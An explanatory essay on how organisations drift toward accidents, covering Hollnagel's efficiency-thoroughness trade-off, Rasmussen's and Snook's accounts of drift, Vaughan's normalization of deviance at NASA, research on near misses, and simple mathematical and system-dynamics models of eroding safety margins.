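Hounsgaard describes a chain of shortcuts in the handling of CT scans in Denmark. To save time for other patients, a general practitioner read only the heading of each scan result and expected it to mention every finding that needed action. The hospital's procedure required the heading to cover only the main finding about suspected cancer, so incidental findings appeared only in the full text. Doctors at the spine centre that received the patients normally looked at the referral and the patient's age but not at the scan, because they had to assess every referral on the day it arrived and reasoned that the hospital and the general practitioner had already checked the scan.

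Like the shortcuts on the Herald, these habits are dangerous mainly in combination, when they let an incidental finding pass three points where somebody could have acted on it. The rules "it has been checked earlier" and "it will be checked later" are especially risky together. If two checkers each rely on the other, a record with both signatures may never have been properly checked.

People may also not know that their colleagues take shortcuts. The procedure at the spine centre allowed two categories, "normal" and "urgent". Between them, the six doctors who sorted the referrals added "urgent +", "urgent ++" and "urgent +++", and also walked over to tell the secretary that a case really was urgent. Each believed that the others followed the procedure.

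Patient Safety Solutions' *ETTO's* (2009), a review of Hollnagel's book, retells a case in which such reliance did serious harm. An oncologist scheduled chemotherapy for a farmer with a stomach tumour before the final pathology report arrived. The oncologist had 35 other patients on the day of the first visit and would soon leave for a two-week conference, and the farmer wanted to start soon to be ready for the hay season. The report identified a different cancer, lymphoma, in small type on its second page, but gave the oncologist's original diagnosis in large type on the first. The pathologist did not phone about the discrepancy, and nobody noticed it. The farmer received the wrong chemotherapy and died after five months.

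Adding a check does not necessarily solve the problem. In *Oncology nurses‘ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications*, 28 per cent of nurses agreed that the double-check is often a superficial routine, and nearly half agreed that two colleagues sometimes make the same error during it. But only 7 per cent thought there were too many checks. The nurses do these checks themselves, but their answers are opinions, not counts of missed errors.

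### From single tasks to drift

A trade-off in one task becomes drift only if the busy-day method continues on quiet days. If the pharmacist halves the checks on a busy Friday and goes back to full ones on Monday, the operating point returns to where it was. Halved checks can easily become routine, because the pharmacist notices the time saved on each occasion, while a missed error is rare and may be discovered elsewhere. After enough busy Fridays, the two minutes spent on a full check on Monday feel wasted. Patient Safety Solutions reports Hollnagel's view that in recurrent work people choose the more efficient method as long as experience suggests it is safe.

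That difference in effort is Rasmussen's effort gradient, and it pushes many small choices in the same direction. Marginal creep can then make the movement hard to reverse, because once the rota is planned around 60 prescriptions, the full check no longer fits into the shift.

Hollnagel therefore explains the individual steps that Rasmussen's diagram takes for granted. Rasmussen adds a safety boundary and an account of where the workload comes from, both of which the trade-off lacks. Hollnagel's principle requires a minimum of thoroughness but gives no way to calculate it.

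### Could the principle be wrong?

The principle seems to fit anything people do. It can describe a pharmacist who rushes as giving up thoroughness and one who checks everything while patients wait as giving up efficiency. The same action can also be given either label. An extra laboratory test looks like thoroughness, but *Efficiency over thoroughness in laboratory testing decision making in primary care* treats test ordering by busy doctors as a choice of efficiency. That is reasonable if a quick order replaces a longer examination, but an analyst who knows the outcome can choose whichever label suits it. The core of the principle, that nobody can spend the same minute twice, is close to arithmetic, and no observation could refute it.

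Critics make a similar complaint about the wider field. Rae, Provan and Aboelssaad (2020), in *A manifesto for Reality-based Safety Science*, write that safety researchers "have stopped competing empirically" and that theorists argue through keynotes and editorials. Hollnagel's broader programme, Safety-II, studies why everyday work goes right. Cooper (2020), in *The Emperor has no clothes*, finds no peer-reviewed evidence on whether its claims are valid. Patient Safety Solutions calls the trade-off "a great concept looking for a useful application" and expects it to be most useful in designing new procedures.

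Hollnagel's book does make a testable claim. Grant and Guthrie (2017), in *Efficiency and thoroughness trade-offs in high-volume organisational routines*, quote him as writing that when demand for output is high, thoroughness falls until the output goals are met. If so, the pharmacist's checks should get shorter or fewer, and catch fewer errors, once the volume passes 46. The informal rules also suggest that, at the same workload, people should check less after a long run of good results and should first drop the checks they think someone else duplicates. To test these predictions, researchers would have to estimate beforehand how much work fits into a shift. Otherwise they could attribute any decline in checking to a lack of time and the absence of a decline to spare time.

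Shao and colleagues provide some support for the prediction about workload. Pharmacists in the Taiwanese hospitals raised about 2 per cent fewer problems with doctors for each additional prescription per pharmacist per day. The decline included problems that the software had already flagged. But pharmacists had to file a report for each problem, so busy ones may have checked the prescriptions but skipped the reports. Dispensing errors showed no clear pattern, with fewer in busier months from 2012 to 2015 and slightly more from 2016 to 2018.

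Pharmacy Times' *What makes pharmacist mistakes more likely* reports that a hospital in Houston had 2.58 errors per 100 shifts when pharmacists verified 100 to 200 orders per shift, 8.44 at 201 to 400 orders, and 11.11 above that. Some of this rise would occur even if pharmacists were just as careful, because twice as many orders give them twice as many chances to make a mistake. The error rate more than tripled between the two lower ranges, which is steeper than the rise in orders, but the increase above 400 orders did not clearly outpace the rise in orders. The study included only 92 errors, all reported voluntarily.

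*Does high workload reduce the quality of healthcare?* examined rural Senegal, where health workers have few patients on average. It found that the number of patients on a given day made no measurable difference to the length of consultations, the share of relevant steps that staff carried out or the quality of treatment. This counts against the claim that more work always means less care. It is compatible with a threshold like the pharmacist's 46 prescriptions, but to confirm one, researchers would have to show that care declines above it.

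The prediction about duplicated checks has some support from interviews and observation. A nursing assistant in *The introduction of a safety checklist in two UK hospital emergency departments* said that the checklist "goes out of the window when the department is busy". Staff prioritised recording observations on the patient's chart and treated the checklist, which repeated them, as expendable. The saw operator's 1,500 safe cuts illustrate the prediction that good past results reduce checking, but they cannot confirm it, and none of these studies tests it at a constant workload.

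Grant and Guthrie's study shows that workload alone does not determine whether an organisation favours efficiency or thoroughness. They compared how eight British general practices handled requests for prescriptions, using 1,787 hours of observation and 62 interviews. Most practices that favoured speed did so because they had too much work. But two practices in deprived urban areas, each with about 9,000 patients and 2,000 requests a week, took different approaches from each other. One let an experienced secretary issue and amend a wide range of drugs with little oversight from doctors. In the other, receptionists could issue only repeat prescriptions that a doctor had already authorised, and doctors reviewed everything else.

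Grant and Guthrie also disagree with Hollnagel's pairing of safety with thoroughness alone, because waiting too long for a medicine can harm a patient too. The doctors who reviewed more requests had less time for other patients, so their thoroughness may have worsened a part of their work that a study of prescribing would not measure.

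## Why lost safety margin goes unnoticed

A pharmacist who now routinely does half the checks may hear no bad news for years, because other people and devices catch most of the errors that slip through. When an error gets further than it should but does no harm, people often take the good outcome as a sign that they are safe.

### How one layer hides the decay of another

Rasmussen traced part of the problem to defence in depth itself. As at Zeebrugge, a lapse in one layer has no immediate visible effect while the others hold. He concluded that such defences are likely to "degenerate systematically through time" wherever pressure to cut costs dominates.

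An invented example shows how large the hidden loss can be. Ten dangerous faults enter a company's software each year. A reviewer reads every change and catches 90 per cent of the faults, which leaves one. An automated test before release catches 99 per cent of the faults the reviewer misses, and any fault that gets past both causes an accident. The company can expect 0.01 accidents a year, or one a century. If the reviewer starts to skim and catches only half the faults, five a year reach the test and the expected number of accidents rises to 0.05 a year. If the company drops review, all ten reach the test and it rises to 0.1.

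Accidents are now ten times as likely, but the company will probably not learn this from its accident record. If accidents happen independently at a steady rate of *r* a year, the chance of none in *t* years is e^(−*rt*). At a rate of 0.1 a year, the chance of three years without an accident is e^(−0.3), or about 74 per cent.

| Reviewer catches | Test catches | Faults the test stops per year | Accidents per year | Chance of three years without an accident |
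|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99% | 0.99 | 0.01 | 97% |
| 50% | 99% | 4.95 | 0.05 | 86% |
| 0% | 99% | 9.9 | 0.1 | 74% |
| 90% | 90% | 0.9 | 0.1 | 74% |
| 0% | 90% | 9 | 1 | 5% |

Three years without an accident are therefore weak evidence that review still works. Someone who initially thought the reviewer was equally likely to be catching 90 per cent of faults or none should raise the probability of 90 per cent only from 50 to 57 per cent. To rule out an accident rate above 0.01 per year with 95 per cent confidence, the company would need about 300 years without an accident.

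The last two rows of the table show what happens when the team that runs the test has also saved time, so that the test catches 90 per cent of faults instead of 99. If the reviewer still catches nine faults in ten, the expected rate is one accident a decade, the same as when review is dropped and the strict test is kept. With both changes, it is one accident a year. A manager who drops review because the test used to catch 99 per cent of faults underestimates the accident rate by a factor of ten, and nothing in the manager's own department would reveal the mistake.

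The company has some warning signs besides accidents. When review stops, the test catches about ten faults a year instead of about one. But somebody has to count them and recognise that a reviewer would once have caught them. A decline in the test is much harder to see. If the reviewer is still working, relaxing the test reduces the number of faults it stops from 0.99 to 0.90 a year, too small a difference to detect within a few years. Rasmussen, who thought of safety as a control problem, wrote that no control system "will perform better than its measuring channel". Unless someone makes a special effort to measure the last layer in a series, accidents may be the only evidence of how well it works.

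The arithmetic assumes that the test catches the faults the reviewer used to catch as reliably as it catches those the reviewer missed. The company has no evidence of this, because every fault that reached the test had already got past the reviewer. Automated tests may be bad at finding faults that a person spots at once, such as a feature that runs without errors but does the wrong job. If the strict test catches only 70 per cent of the nine faults that the reviewer used to stop, dropping review leads to 2.7 accidents a year instead of 0.1. But if both layers are good at catching the same easy faults, dropping review adds fewer accidents than the table suggests.

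### Snook's practical drift

In the software company, the reviewer and the testers each relied on what the manual said about how thorough the other was supposed to be. Scott Snook found that similar reliance contributed to a 1994 accident in which US forces shot down two of their own Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq. Different units had adapted the rules to their own work, and each assumed that the others still followed the originals.

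Snook called this process *practical drift*. As Maritime Safety Innovation Lab's *The Anatomy of Drift* summarises it, the official rules are the same for everyone and rarely change, while each unit has its own tasks, which change constantly. People in a unit find that they cannot do their work if they follow every rule, so they develop workarounds, which become the local standard. This becomes dangerous when nobody tells the people at the centre, who keep planning as if everyone followed the written rules.

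Such differences can be harmless for years while the units rarely interact, but they become dangerous when one unit's safety depends on another following the manual. The doctors at the Danish spine centre, with their private grades of urgency, were in a similar position.

Snook's explanation depends less on efficiency pressure than Rasmussen's. A unit with enough money and staff may still depart from a rule because the rule fits the local task badly. The departure may even make the unit's own work safer. The loss of margin comes from the mismatch between different units' practices, so an inspector who visited the units one at a time could find sensible practice in each and miss the danger.

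Snook wrote this account knowing that the accident had happened, and hindsight makes any such path look more definite than it was. The account does not show how often units adapt their rules in this way and still work together safely. But it suggests a check that an organisation can make in advance, which is to ask each unit what it believes the others do and compare the answers with what they actually do.

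### O-ring erosion before Challenger

In Snook's case, daily work no longer followed the written rules. The sociologist Diane Vaughan described how an organisation can lose margin even while its members follow the rules. She studied the Space Shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven astronauts. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed to stop hot gas from escaping through a joint in a booster rocket. In 1996 Vaughan introduced the term *normalization of deviance* for how people come to treat a departure from a safety standard as normal after repeating it without disaster.

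NASA and Morton Thiokol, the booster contractor, had known about the O-ring problem for years. Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues (2023), in *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance*, report that engineers found erosion on the primary O-rings after 14 of the previous 24 missions, including nine of the last ten. They also found signs of leaked gas on most of those nine flights, and erosion on secondary O-rings, which served as backups.

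NASA had placed the O-rings in its "Criticality 1" category, for parts whose failure would probably destroy the vehicle or kill the crew. This formally constrained launches, but managers repeatedly waived the constraint, citing the success of earlier missions. Thiokol did not expect to solve the problem soon, but proposed that NASA treat it as closed. A manager responsible for the boosters later said that because erosion was "accepted and indeed expected", it no longer counted as an anomaly that had to be resolved before the next flight.

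The successful flights were weaker evidence of safety than the managers thought. Even if each launch had carried a 1 in 25 chance of disaster, there would have been about a 38 per cent chance that all 24 would succeed. The flights also took place in different conditions, and success in mild weather was little evidence that a launch in the cold would be safe. The backup ring made the record harder to interpret, as the automated test did in the software company, because a safe return did not show how much protection was left.

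On the evening before the launch, with about −1 °C forecast, Thiokol engineers warned that the O-rings might not seal properly. They had too little test data to know how the rings would behave below 12 °C. NASA had already delayed the launch several times, and its managers did not accept the lack of data as a reason to delay again. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026), which argues that AI developers show the same pattern, describes this as a reversal of the burden of proof. Engineers had once needed to show that a flight was safe, but now those who wanted to wait had to show that it was unsafe, so the lack of test data counted in favour of launching.

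According to Barkett and colleagues' summary of Vaughan's account, the people who authorised the launch were competent and experienced and sincerely believed it was safe. They were wrong, but the organisation had given them years of information and reasoning that supported the belief. Vaughan rejected what sociologists call the "amoral calculator" model, in which the managers weighed the astronauts' lives against the schedule and took a chance.

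They had also followed the rules. Engineers documented the erosion, managers assessed it, and those with the authority to waive the launch constraint did so. Through these procedures, NASA came to treat a fault in the most critical category as an acceptable risk. An auditor who compared the paperwork with the procedures could therefore have found everything in order, whereas checking the saw operator's work against the instructions would have revealed the skipped push stick on the first day.

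Vaughan's argument allows that people knew of some danger. The same booster manager said that the launch would involve "essentially the same risk" as every flight since engineers first saw erosion. His mistake was to treat that risk as constant and already tested. This explanation is more persuasive for the years of gradual acceptance than for the final evening, when engineers raised a specific objection about conditions outside their data. By then the engineers had told the managers why this flight might be different, even if the managers did not believe them.

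### Near misses that feel like successes

Vaughan's account includes the psychological claim that people feel safer after escaping harm by luck. Researchers can test this claim without waiting for a disaster, and Dillon and Tinsley (2008) did so in two sets of experiments in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*. They defined a near miss as an event in which chance helped avert failure.

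In the first study, students, NASA employees and NASA contractors rated a project manager whose decisions had led to a success, a near miss or a failure. They rated the near-miss manager about the same as the successful one, and their ratings of both differed significantly from those of the manager who had failed. Chance helped to separate the near miss from the failure, so people judging the quality of the decisions should have rated those two managers much alike. A near miss also reveals a weakness that an uneventful success does not, so there was reason to rate the near-miss manager below the successful one.

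Pilots judge other pilots in much the same way. PsyPost's *Cognitive psychology research suggests pilots could be learning the wrong lessons* reports on a study whose participants read about flights that took off into the same conditions but ended differently. Participants thought the pilots who crashed had made worse decisions and taken more risk than those who had no incident, but they judged the pilots who had a close call very similarly to those who had no incident.

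Dillon and Tinsley's second set of experiments examined people's own choices. In one, everyone saw the same data on failures, but only one group also read a paragraph about earlier near misses. Another was a simulation in which students entered each day's operations, could look up estimates of wheel damage, and earned money based on the results. People who had information about near misses chose the riskier option more readily because they perceived less risk.

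This would not always be a mistake. Surviving a danger is some evidence that it is small, just as three quiet years in the software company justified a move from 50 to 57 per cent. Dillon and Tinsley considered whether their participants were updating their estimates in this way, and concluded that people's sense of risk had fallen but that they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. A person could therefore quote the correct odds and still feel safe enough to take the risk. Dillon and Tinsley speculate that the feeling comes from association and the estimate from following rules.

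Coin tosses provide a cleaner test, because past luck doesn't affect the next toss. In the experiments in *People calibrate future expectations to past performance when predicting transparently random events*, people first predicted a series of tosses and then bet on how many of the next five they would get right. The payoff doubled at each step, from 25 cents for at least zero correct predictions to 8 dollars for all five. Everyone's best bet was at least three correct, which paid 2 dollars half the time, or 1 dollar on average. Yet in three of the experiments, people who had been luckier in their first predictions made riskier bets. The first experiment, which used a yes-or-no measure of risk-taking, did not detect the effect.

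Kirshner (2021), in *Construal level theory and risky decision making following near‐miss events*, attributes the riskier choices that can follow near misses to *base-rate neglect*, in which people give too much weight to the details of the case at hand and too little to how often such cases go wrong. An engineer who remembers a particular shuttle returning safely may find that flight more convincing than a table showing erosion on all the other flights.

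Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that a near miss can make people more or less cautious, depending on how they interpret it. People who see it as a disaster that did not occur underestimate the danger next time and take more risk, while those who see it as a disaster that almost happened take more precautions. The pattern held for people with different levels of expertise and for hazards that included hurricanes and deep-water oil drilling.

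Evidence from a real evacuation also counts against a general rule that people relax after a lucky escape. Dillon's *Close encounters* describes a study by Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter of how people in South Carolina responded to two hurricanes in 1996. The first, Hurricane Bertha, missed the state and struck North Carolina instead. Dow and Cutter found no "cry wolf" effect in which this miss led more people to ignore warnings and stay when Hurricane Fran approached.

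In layered defences, every fault that a later layer stops can be read as a success or as a warning. After the software company drops review, the test stops about ten dangerous faults a year. The team that runs the test can report ten successes, or ten occasions when only one layer was left to prevent an accident. Both reports are accurate, but the first gives managers no reason to bring the reviewer back.

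NASA's records provide evidence of how organisations drift over years, a timescale that laboratory experiments lasting an afternoon don't cover. Sedlar and colleagues describe a study in which a team including Dillon and Tinsley analysed the anomalies that NASA staff reported on shuttle missions before and after the Challenger (1986) and Columbia (2003) disasters. Reports were far more frequent on early missions than on the later ones that preceded the disasters. Engineers may have fixed the faults, but the analysts thought it more likely that staff had come to regard some anomalies as normal and stopped reporting them. The number of reports would fall in either case, so it cannot alone show which explanation is right.

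The loss of the space shuttle Columbia supports the analysts' view. Pieces of insulating foam had broken off the fuel tank on at least 30 earlier missions, and NASA had classed this as an in-flight anomaly. Only months before the disaster, it downgraded the problem to an "action item". A piece of foam then punctured Columbia's wing, and the damage destroyed the shuttle and killed its crew during re-entry. NASA had lost Challenger to a known and recurring fault 17 years earlier, so one well-publicised disaster had not permanently changed how its staff judged such faults.

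### Normalization of deviance in other industries

Researchers have since used Vaughan's term to explain events in many other industries. Sedlar and colleagues searched four databases in February 2021 for papers that used it or close variants such as "risk normalization". Of the 147 papers they found, 33 met their criteria. Fourteen of these were about health care, and nine were about process industries such as oil, chemicals and nuclear power. The remaining ten covered other fields, such as rail, aviation and firefighting, or high-risk industries in general.

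Some of these papers describe the kind of shortcut Hollnagel studied. Clinicians disconnect a patient's monitors before the anaesthetic has fully worn off so the next operation can start sooner. Firefighters skip safety checks before they enter a damaged building. Other papers show how a warning can lose its meaning while still in use. On some railway journeys, drivers routinely travel under cautionary signals the whole way, so another one doesn't indicate anything unusual. In one hospital, staff had to report incidents through a slow, hard-to-use online system, and common problems went unreported and became part of everyday practice.

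Several papers also warn that workers may respond to a new protective measure by taking less care, as Rasmussen thought drivers did with better brakes, because they see the measure as the solution to a known problem instead of as a backup. In the software company, this would mean adding the automated test and then letting the reviewer skim.

The term "normalization of deviance" has broadened in meaning. Vaughan used it to describe how NASA formally accepted hardware that did not perform as its designers intended. Much of the later literature applies it to workers who depart from standard procedures and become less sensitive to the risk. Both processes depend on good outcomes. An inspector can detect skipped steps by watching people work, but detecting the formal acceptance of a fault requires comparing today's standard with the original one.

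People who relax a standard after a long quiet period may also be right to do so. One paper in the review notes that when a departure from the original procedure does no apparent harm, people may conclude that the procedure was too cautious. Another describes a "cycle of failure" in which an organisation starts with strict precautions and has few accidents, so its managers remove precautions that seem to waste money until a major failure occurs. Some precautions are wasteful, but a short accident-free record looks much the same whether a precaution was unnecessary or the organisation has been lucky.

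Sedlar and colleagues combined the factors mentioned in the papers into a model, including production pressure, leadership, culture, reduced sensitivity to risk and the absence of bad consequences. They found production pressure in 11 of the 14 health care papers. Reduced sensitivity to risk appeared in only three of those 14, but in eight of the nine papers on process industries. The reviewers suggest that clinicians' strong sense of individual responsibility and blame may keep the subject hidden, though the difference could equally reflect what researchers in each field choose to write about.

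The evidence behind the model is thin. According to the reviewers, 21 of the papers relied on data that others had collected, and seven of the rest were case studies. Only one person coded the texts, nobody assessed the quality of the individual studies, and the model has not been tested. A few papers included interviews or direct observation, but these studies involved a few dozen people at most. In one, experienced pilots said they had become used to the risks of flying in bad weather.

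The review's search method also limits what it can show. The reviewers searched for the name of the concept, so they mainly found papers by researchers who already thought it explained something. They would not have found an organisation that worked under the same pressure for decades and kept its standards, unless someone had written about it using that concept. Barkett and colleagues therefore go too far when they cite the review as consistent evidence of these dynamics in every sector examined. The review shows that researchers in many industries find the idea useful for explaining accidents and shortcuts.

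## Mathematical models of drift

Rasmussen, Hollnagel and Vaughan explain why a way of working tends to lose safety margin, but not how fast this happens or how long it can continue before an accident. Mathematical models can answer both questions if someone supplies the numbers. In his original diagram, Rasmussen likened people's small experiments at work to Brownian movement, and the simplest model takes this comparison literally. He gave no equation, but a standard one describes a particle that moves randomly while a current carries it along.

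### A random walk with a current

The model has three parameters: the initial safety margin *M*, the margin *v* that steady pressure removes each week, and the typical size *s* of the random change in a week. After *t* weeks, the margin is *M* − *vt* on average, with a standard deviation of *s*√*t*. The random changes add up because they last. For example, if a new colleague brings a hastier habit this week, the next week starts with the reduced margin.

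Suppose the second check in the imaginary pharmacy catches 90 per cent of wrong doses, and an accident follows as soon as it catches only 80 per cent, so *M* is 10 percentage points. Let *v* be 0.1 points a week and *s* 0.5 points. The mean time until the margin runs out is *M*/*v*, or 100 weeks. The variance of that time is *Ms*²/*v*³, or 2,500, so the standard deviation is 50 weeks. Under the same pressure, a pharmacy may have its accident within a year or go three years without one.

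The table shows what happens when one number changes and the others stay the same.

| Case | Mean time to crossing | Standard deviation | Crossed within 26 weeks | Within 52 weeks | Within 104 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *v* = 0.1, *s* = 0.5 | 100 weeks | 50 weeks | 0.3% | 13% | 63% |
| Drift doubled, *v* = 0.2 | 50 weeks | 18 weeks | 4% | 61% | 99% |
| Variation doubled, *s* = 1 | 100 weeks | 100 weeks | 12% | 38% | 68% |
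| No drift, *v* = 0 | Infinite | Not defined | Under 0.1% | 0.6% | 5% |

Doubling the drift halves the mean time to an accident but raises the chance of one in the first year almost fivefold. Doubling the random variation leaves the mean at 100 weeks but nearly triples the first-year risk. This agrees with Cook and Rasmussen's point about hospitals that the size of an organisation's movements matters as well as its distance from the boundary.

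Removing the pressure helps a great deal, but even without drift, random changes will eventually use up the margin, although the wait can be so long that its average is infinite. Lasting protection requires a counter-gradient. If the manager's audits raise the catch rate by 0.1 points a week instead of letting it fall by that amount, the chance of ever crossing the boundary is e^(−2*vM*/*s*²), where *v* is now the speed of movement away from the boundary. This gives e^(−8), or about 0.03 per cent. With a push only a fifth as strong, the chance is e^(−1.6), or 20 per cent.

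Those figures assume that the push never stops and that the margin can grow without limit, but no check can catch more than 100 per cent of wrong doses. A campaign that ends has a much smaller effect. If audits reverse the drift for 13 weeks, the expected catch rate at the end is 91.3 per cent instead of 88.7. The old drift resumes when the audits stop, and the expected accident comes in about week 126 instead of week 100.

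### Savings every week, an accident later

With the same numbers, drift can look like good management. If each week's small economies reduce the pharmacy's weekly costs by a further £100, the pharmacy has saved £35,100 in total by the end of week 26. The chance of an accident by then is 0.3 per cent. If an accident costs £2 million, the expected cost is about £6,000, so the savings over the half-year are greater than the expected cost of an accident.

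Over a full year, the savings don't cover the expected cost of an accident. They reach £137,800 by week 52, but a 13 per cent chance of losing £2 million has an expected cost of about £260,000. Still, 87 out of 100 such pharmacies would finish the year with the savings and no accident. If head office compared their accounts, it would probably recommend the new way of working to the other 13.

The trend is also hard to see in the pharmacy's own data. In any one week, random variation is five times the size of the drift, so the catch rate rises in about 42 per cent of weeks. Even a manager who could measure the rate exactly every week would have trouble proving a decline, because the average weekly change over *t* weeks has a standard error of *s*/√*t*. After 25 weeks the standard error is 0.1 points, as large as the drift itself. The drift is twice its standard error, a common threshold for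 treating a trend as real, only after 100 weeks, and by then 59 per cent of these pharmacies would already have had their accident.

The manager would do better to look at the level instead of the trend. A catch rate of 84 per cent leaves four points of margin, whether drift or bad luck brought it there. But this only helps if the manager knows that the boundary is at 80, and real organisations seldom have such a figure. Records are plentiful in software, but even there, models learned from a system's past can go out of date before any rare boundary event occurs, as Krasnovsky (2026) notes in *Toward Operationalizing Rasmussen*.

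### When the organisation's own limits move

The random walk model assumes constant pressure and leaves out people's beliefs about what is safe. In practice, both the pressure and the beliefs change, partly in response to the drift itself. Researchers can include these effects in a *system dynamics* model, a simulation built from quantities that accumulate, called stocks, and the feedback loops that connect them. Balancing loops counteract a change, as a thermostat does, while reinforcing loops amplify it.

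In 2021, Morrison and Wears built a model of this kind from Rasmussen's diagram. *Dynamic Safety Modelling for Ship Management Performance* (Nizar, Nakamura and colleagues, 2022) describes its structure and extends it to shipping companies. Morrison and Wears reduced the diagram to a single vertical scale on which higher means safer, and merged the economic and workload boundaries into one efficiency boundary at the top. The real safety boundary is near the bottom, and the marginal boundary, the limit the organisation sets itself, is a little above it.

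The operating point moves up and down between these limits. As it sinks toward the marginal boundary, people worry and safety pressure pushes it back up. As it rises toward the efficiency boundary, work becomes too expensive or tiring and efficiency pressure pushes it down. These two balancing loops alone would keep the operating point somewhere in the middle. The model also includes excursions, which are temporary dips toward danger that a busy week, for example, might cause.

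Two reinforcing loops move the middle itself downward. In the first, called marginal creep, the marginal boundary moves down after the operating point drops below it without causing an accident. The operating point is then further from the limit that worries people, so safety pressure weakens and the next excursion starts from a lower position. In the second, the efficiency boundary adapts after a period of cheaper work without an accident. Managers come to expect the lower cost and now consider a level of care they used to afford too expensive. In simulations, the model reproduced the behaviour that Rasmussen described, including organisations that repeatedly operate close to the margin.

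A hypothetical calculation shows how much the second of these loops matters. The efficiency boundary starts at 80, the marginal boundary at 40 and the real safety boundary at 20, and the operating point settles halfway between the first two, at 60. Every few months, a busy spell temporarily lowers the operating point by 25. The first dip takes it to 35, below the marginal boundary but well above the real one. No accident follows, so people move the marginal boundary halfway to that low point, from 40 to 37.5. In one version of the calculation, the efficiency boundary stays at 80, while in the other, managers lower it by as much as the marginal boundary has fallen.

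| Busy spell | Lowest point if only the marginal boundary moves | Lowest point if both boundaries move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.0 | 35.0 |
| 2 | 33.8 | 32.5 |
| 3 | 32.8 | 30.0 |
| 4 | 32.1 | 27.5 |
| 5 | 31.6 | 25.0 |
| 6 | 31.2 | 22.5 |
| 7 | 30.9 | 20.0 |

If only the marginal boundary moves, each dip overshoots it by less than the last, and the lowest point levels off at 30. The organisation loses some margin but never has an accident. If managers also get used to the savings, every dip overshoots the marginal boundary by the same amount, and the seventh reaches the real boundary. Under these assumptions, marginal creep causes an accident only if managers also come to expect the lower costs.

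The size of the dips also matters. If busy spells lowered the operating point by 19 instead of 25, it would never fall below the marginal boundary, and neither boundary would move. If an organisation refused to revise its limit after a dip that happened not to cause an accident, the lowest point would stay at 35 however often busy spells came.

### Ships and their head offices

Nizar and colleagues objected to merging workload with cost. In shipping, the people who control the budget work ashore, while the crew at sea get tired. To save money, some companies sail without a third mate, which leaves more work for the rest of the crew. The crew then look for shortcuts and may not report them. Nizar and colleagues therefore gave workload its own boundary and distinguished the excursions that happen on board from those that managers know about.

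The extended model was run 100 times for each of two scenarios. In one, managers did not notice the shortcuts caused by workload on board. In the other, they knew about the shortcuts and adjusted the pressure accordingly. Over ten simulated years, the uninformed companies averaged 8.6 accidents and the informed ones 5.0, or 42 per cent fewer. Over a single year the averages were 0.40 and 0.26, but individual runs varied so much that chance could plausibly account for the difference.

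The uninformed companies' accident rate also rose with the length of the simulation, from 0.40 a year in one-year runs to 0.86 a year in ten-year runs. The simulation starts in balance, and the dips and the sinking boundary evidently take time to wear down the margin. A company that judged its policy by the first year would underestimate the ten-year rate by about half.

Companies with good information still had an accident every two years. The absolute numbers mean little because the variables have no units and Nizar and colleagues based their values on theory and assumption. The comparison shows that, in a model where managers respond to the danger they see, hiding part of it from them makes accidents more frequent. This result is close to what the model assumes, but the simulation also shows that the effect takes years to become clear.

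Liu and Triantis model organisations that focus on safety after a serious error and gradually lose that focus. They find that the delay before an organisation responds strongly affects how this cycle of learning and forgetting develops. If the random-walk pharmacy followed this cycle, it would restore some margin after each accident and then resume drifting. The pharmacy can expect an accident about every 100 weeks if its response brings the catch rate back to 90 per cent, or every 50 weeks if the rate returns only to 85 per cent.

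### A standard that falls more easily than it rises

Most of these models have never been based on or tested against data from a real organisation. An older model is an exception, although it concerns service quality rather than accidents. In *Cutting Corners and Working Overtime*, Oliva and Sterman (2001) estimated their model from the records of a bank's lending centre, supplemented by interviews and observation. They wanted to explain why service quality was declining across the American economy, where an index of customer satisfaction with services had fallen by 5 percentage points between 1994 and 2000.

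Oliva and Sterman argue that services differ from manufactured products in ways that interact with ordinary management practices to lower the quality of service, and can lock a whole industry into a cycle of falling standards. Staff produce a service as the customer receives it, so a lending centre cannot stockpile loan decisions in a quiet month to use in a busy one. The quality of a service is hard to measure. A service also consists largely of people's time, so the easiest way to save money is to spend less time on each customer.

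When more orders came in than the centre's staff could comfortably handle, they could work overtime or spend less time on each order. Under pressure they spent less time on each order, as Hollnagel's principle predicts. The model also includes the staff's internal standard, meaning the time they thought an order deserved, and this standard followed the time they actually spent.

If *S* is the time the standard calls for and *T* is the time staff actually spend, the standard changes at a rate of (*T* − *S*)/*τ*, where *τ* is the time people take to get used to a new level. Oliva and Sterman allowed *τ* to differ between downward and upward movements, and estimated that it was much shorter for downward ones. The standard fell readily when staff spent less time than it called for, but it hardly recovered, if at all, when they had time to spare.

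This asymmetry can produce drift even if the average workload never changes. Suppose a centre starts with a standard of 60 minutes per order and alternates between ten busy weeks and ten quiet ones. Staff spend 10 per cent less time per order than the current standard in busy weeks, and 10 per cent more in quiet weeks. If *τ* is 20 weeks for downward movement, the standard falls to about 57 minutes after the first busy spell. If it rose as easily as it fell, the quiet spell would bring it back to 60, and the cycle could repeat indefinitely.

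If the standard never rises, it is still 57 minutes when the next busy spell starts. After five such cycles, a little under two years, it is about 47 minutes. The standard has fallen by more than a fifth, although quiet weeks were as common as busy ones. Even if the standard recovers at a quarter of the speed at which it falls, it still drops to about 50 minutes.

In the random walk, by contrast, fluctuations have no preferred direction, so drift requires a separate, steady pressure. With an asymmetric standard, the fluctuations themselves produce drift, and Rasmussen's gradients need not act all the time. Drift can occur if people occasionally have too much to do and nobody restores the old standard afterwards. As with the pharmacy rota planned around 60 prescriptions, managers can then make the decline permanent by basing staffing on recent times and hiring for 47 minutes an order instead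 of 60.

The bank provides stronger evidence than the simulated ships, but it is only one centre. Time per order can also fall without any loss to the customer, because staff become more skilled or get better software. Because the centre was short of staff most of the time, researchers had few chances to see whether the standard would recover in a long quiet period. The estimates support one step in the account of drift, that a standard of care can fall after practice does and stay low. But a hurried loan decision is not an accident, and the estimates do not show how close the bank was to any boundary.

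### From assumptions to real organisations

A simulation can show that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, which verbal theories often leave unclear. Rasmussen's diagram did not make it obvious that a marginal boundary could creep downward slowly and indefinitely without causing an accident, or that quiet periods might fail to undo the effect of busy ones. The random walk also makes Rasmussen's "very likely" more exact, because in it any steady drift toward a fixed boundary eventually reaches it, and only the timing is uncertain.

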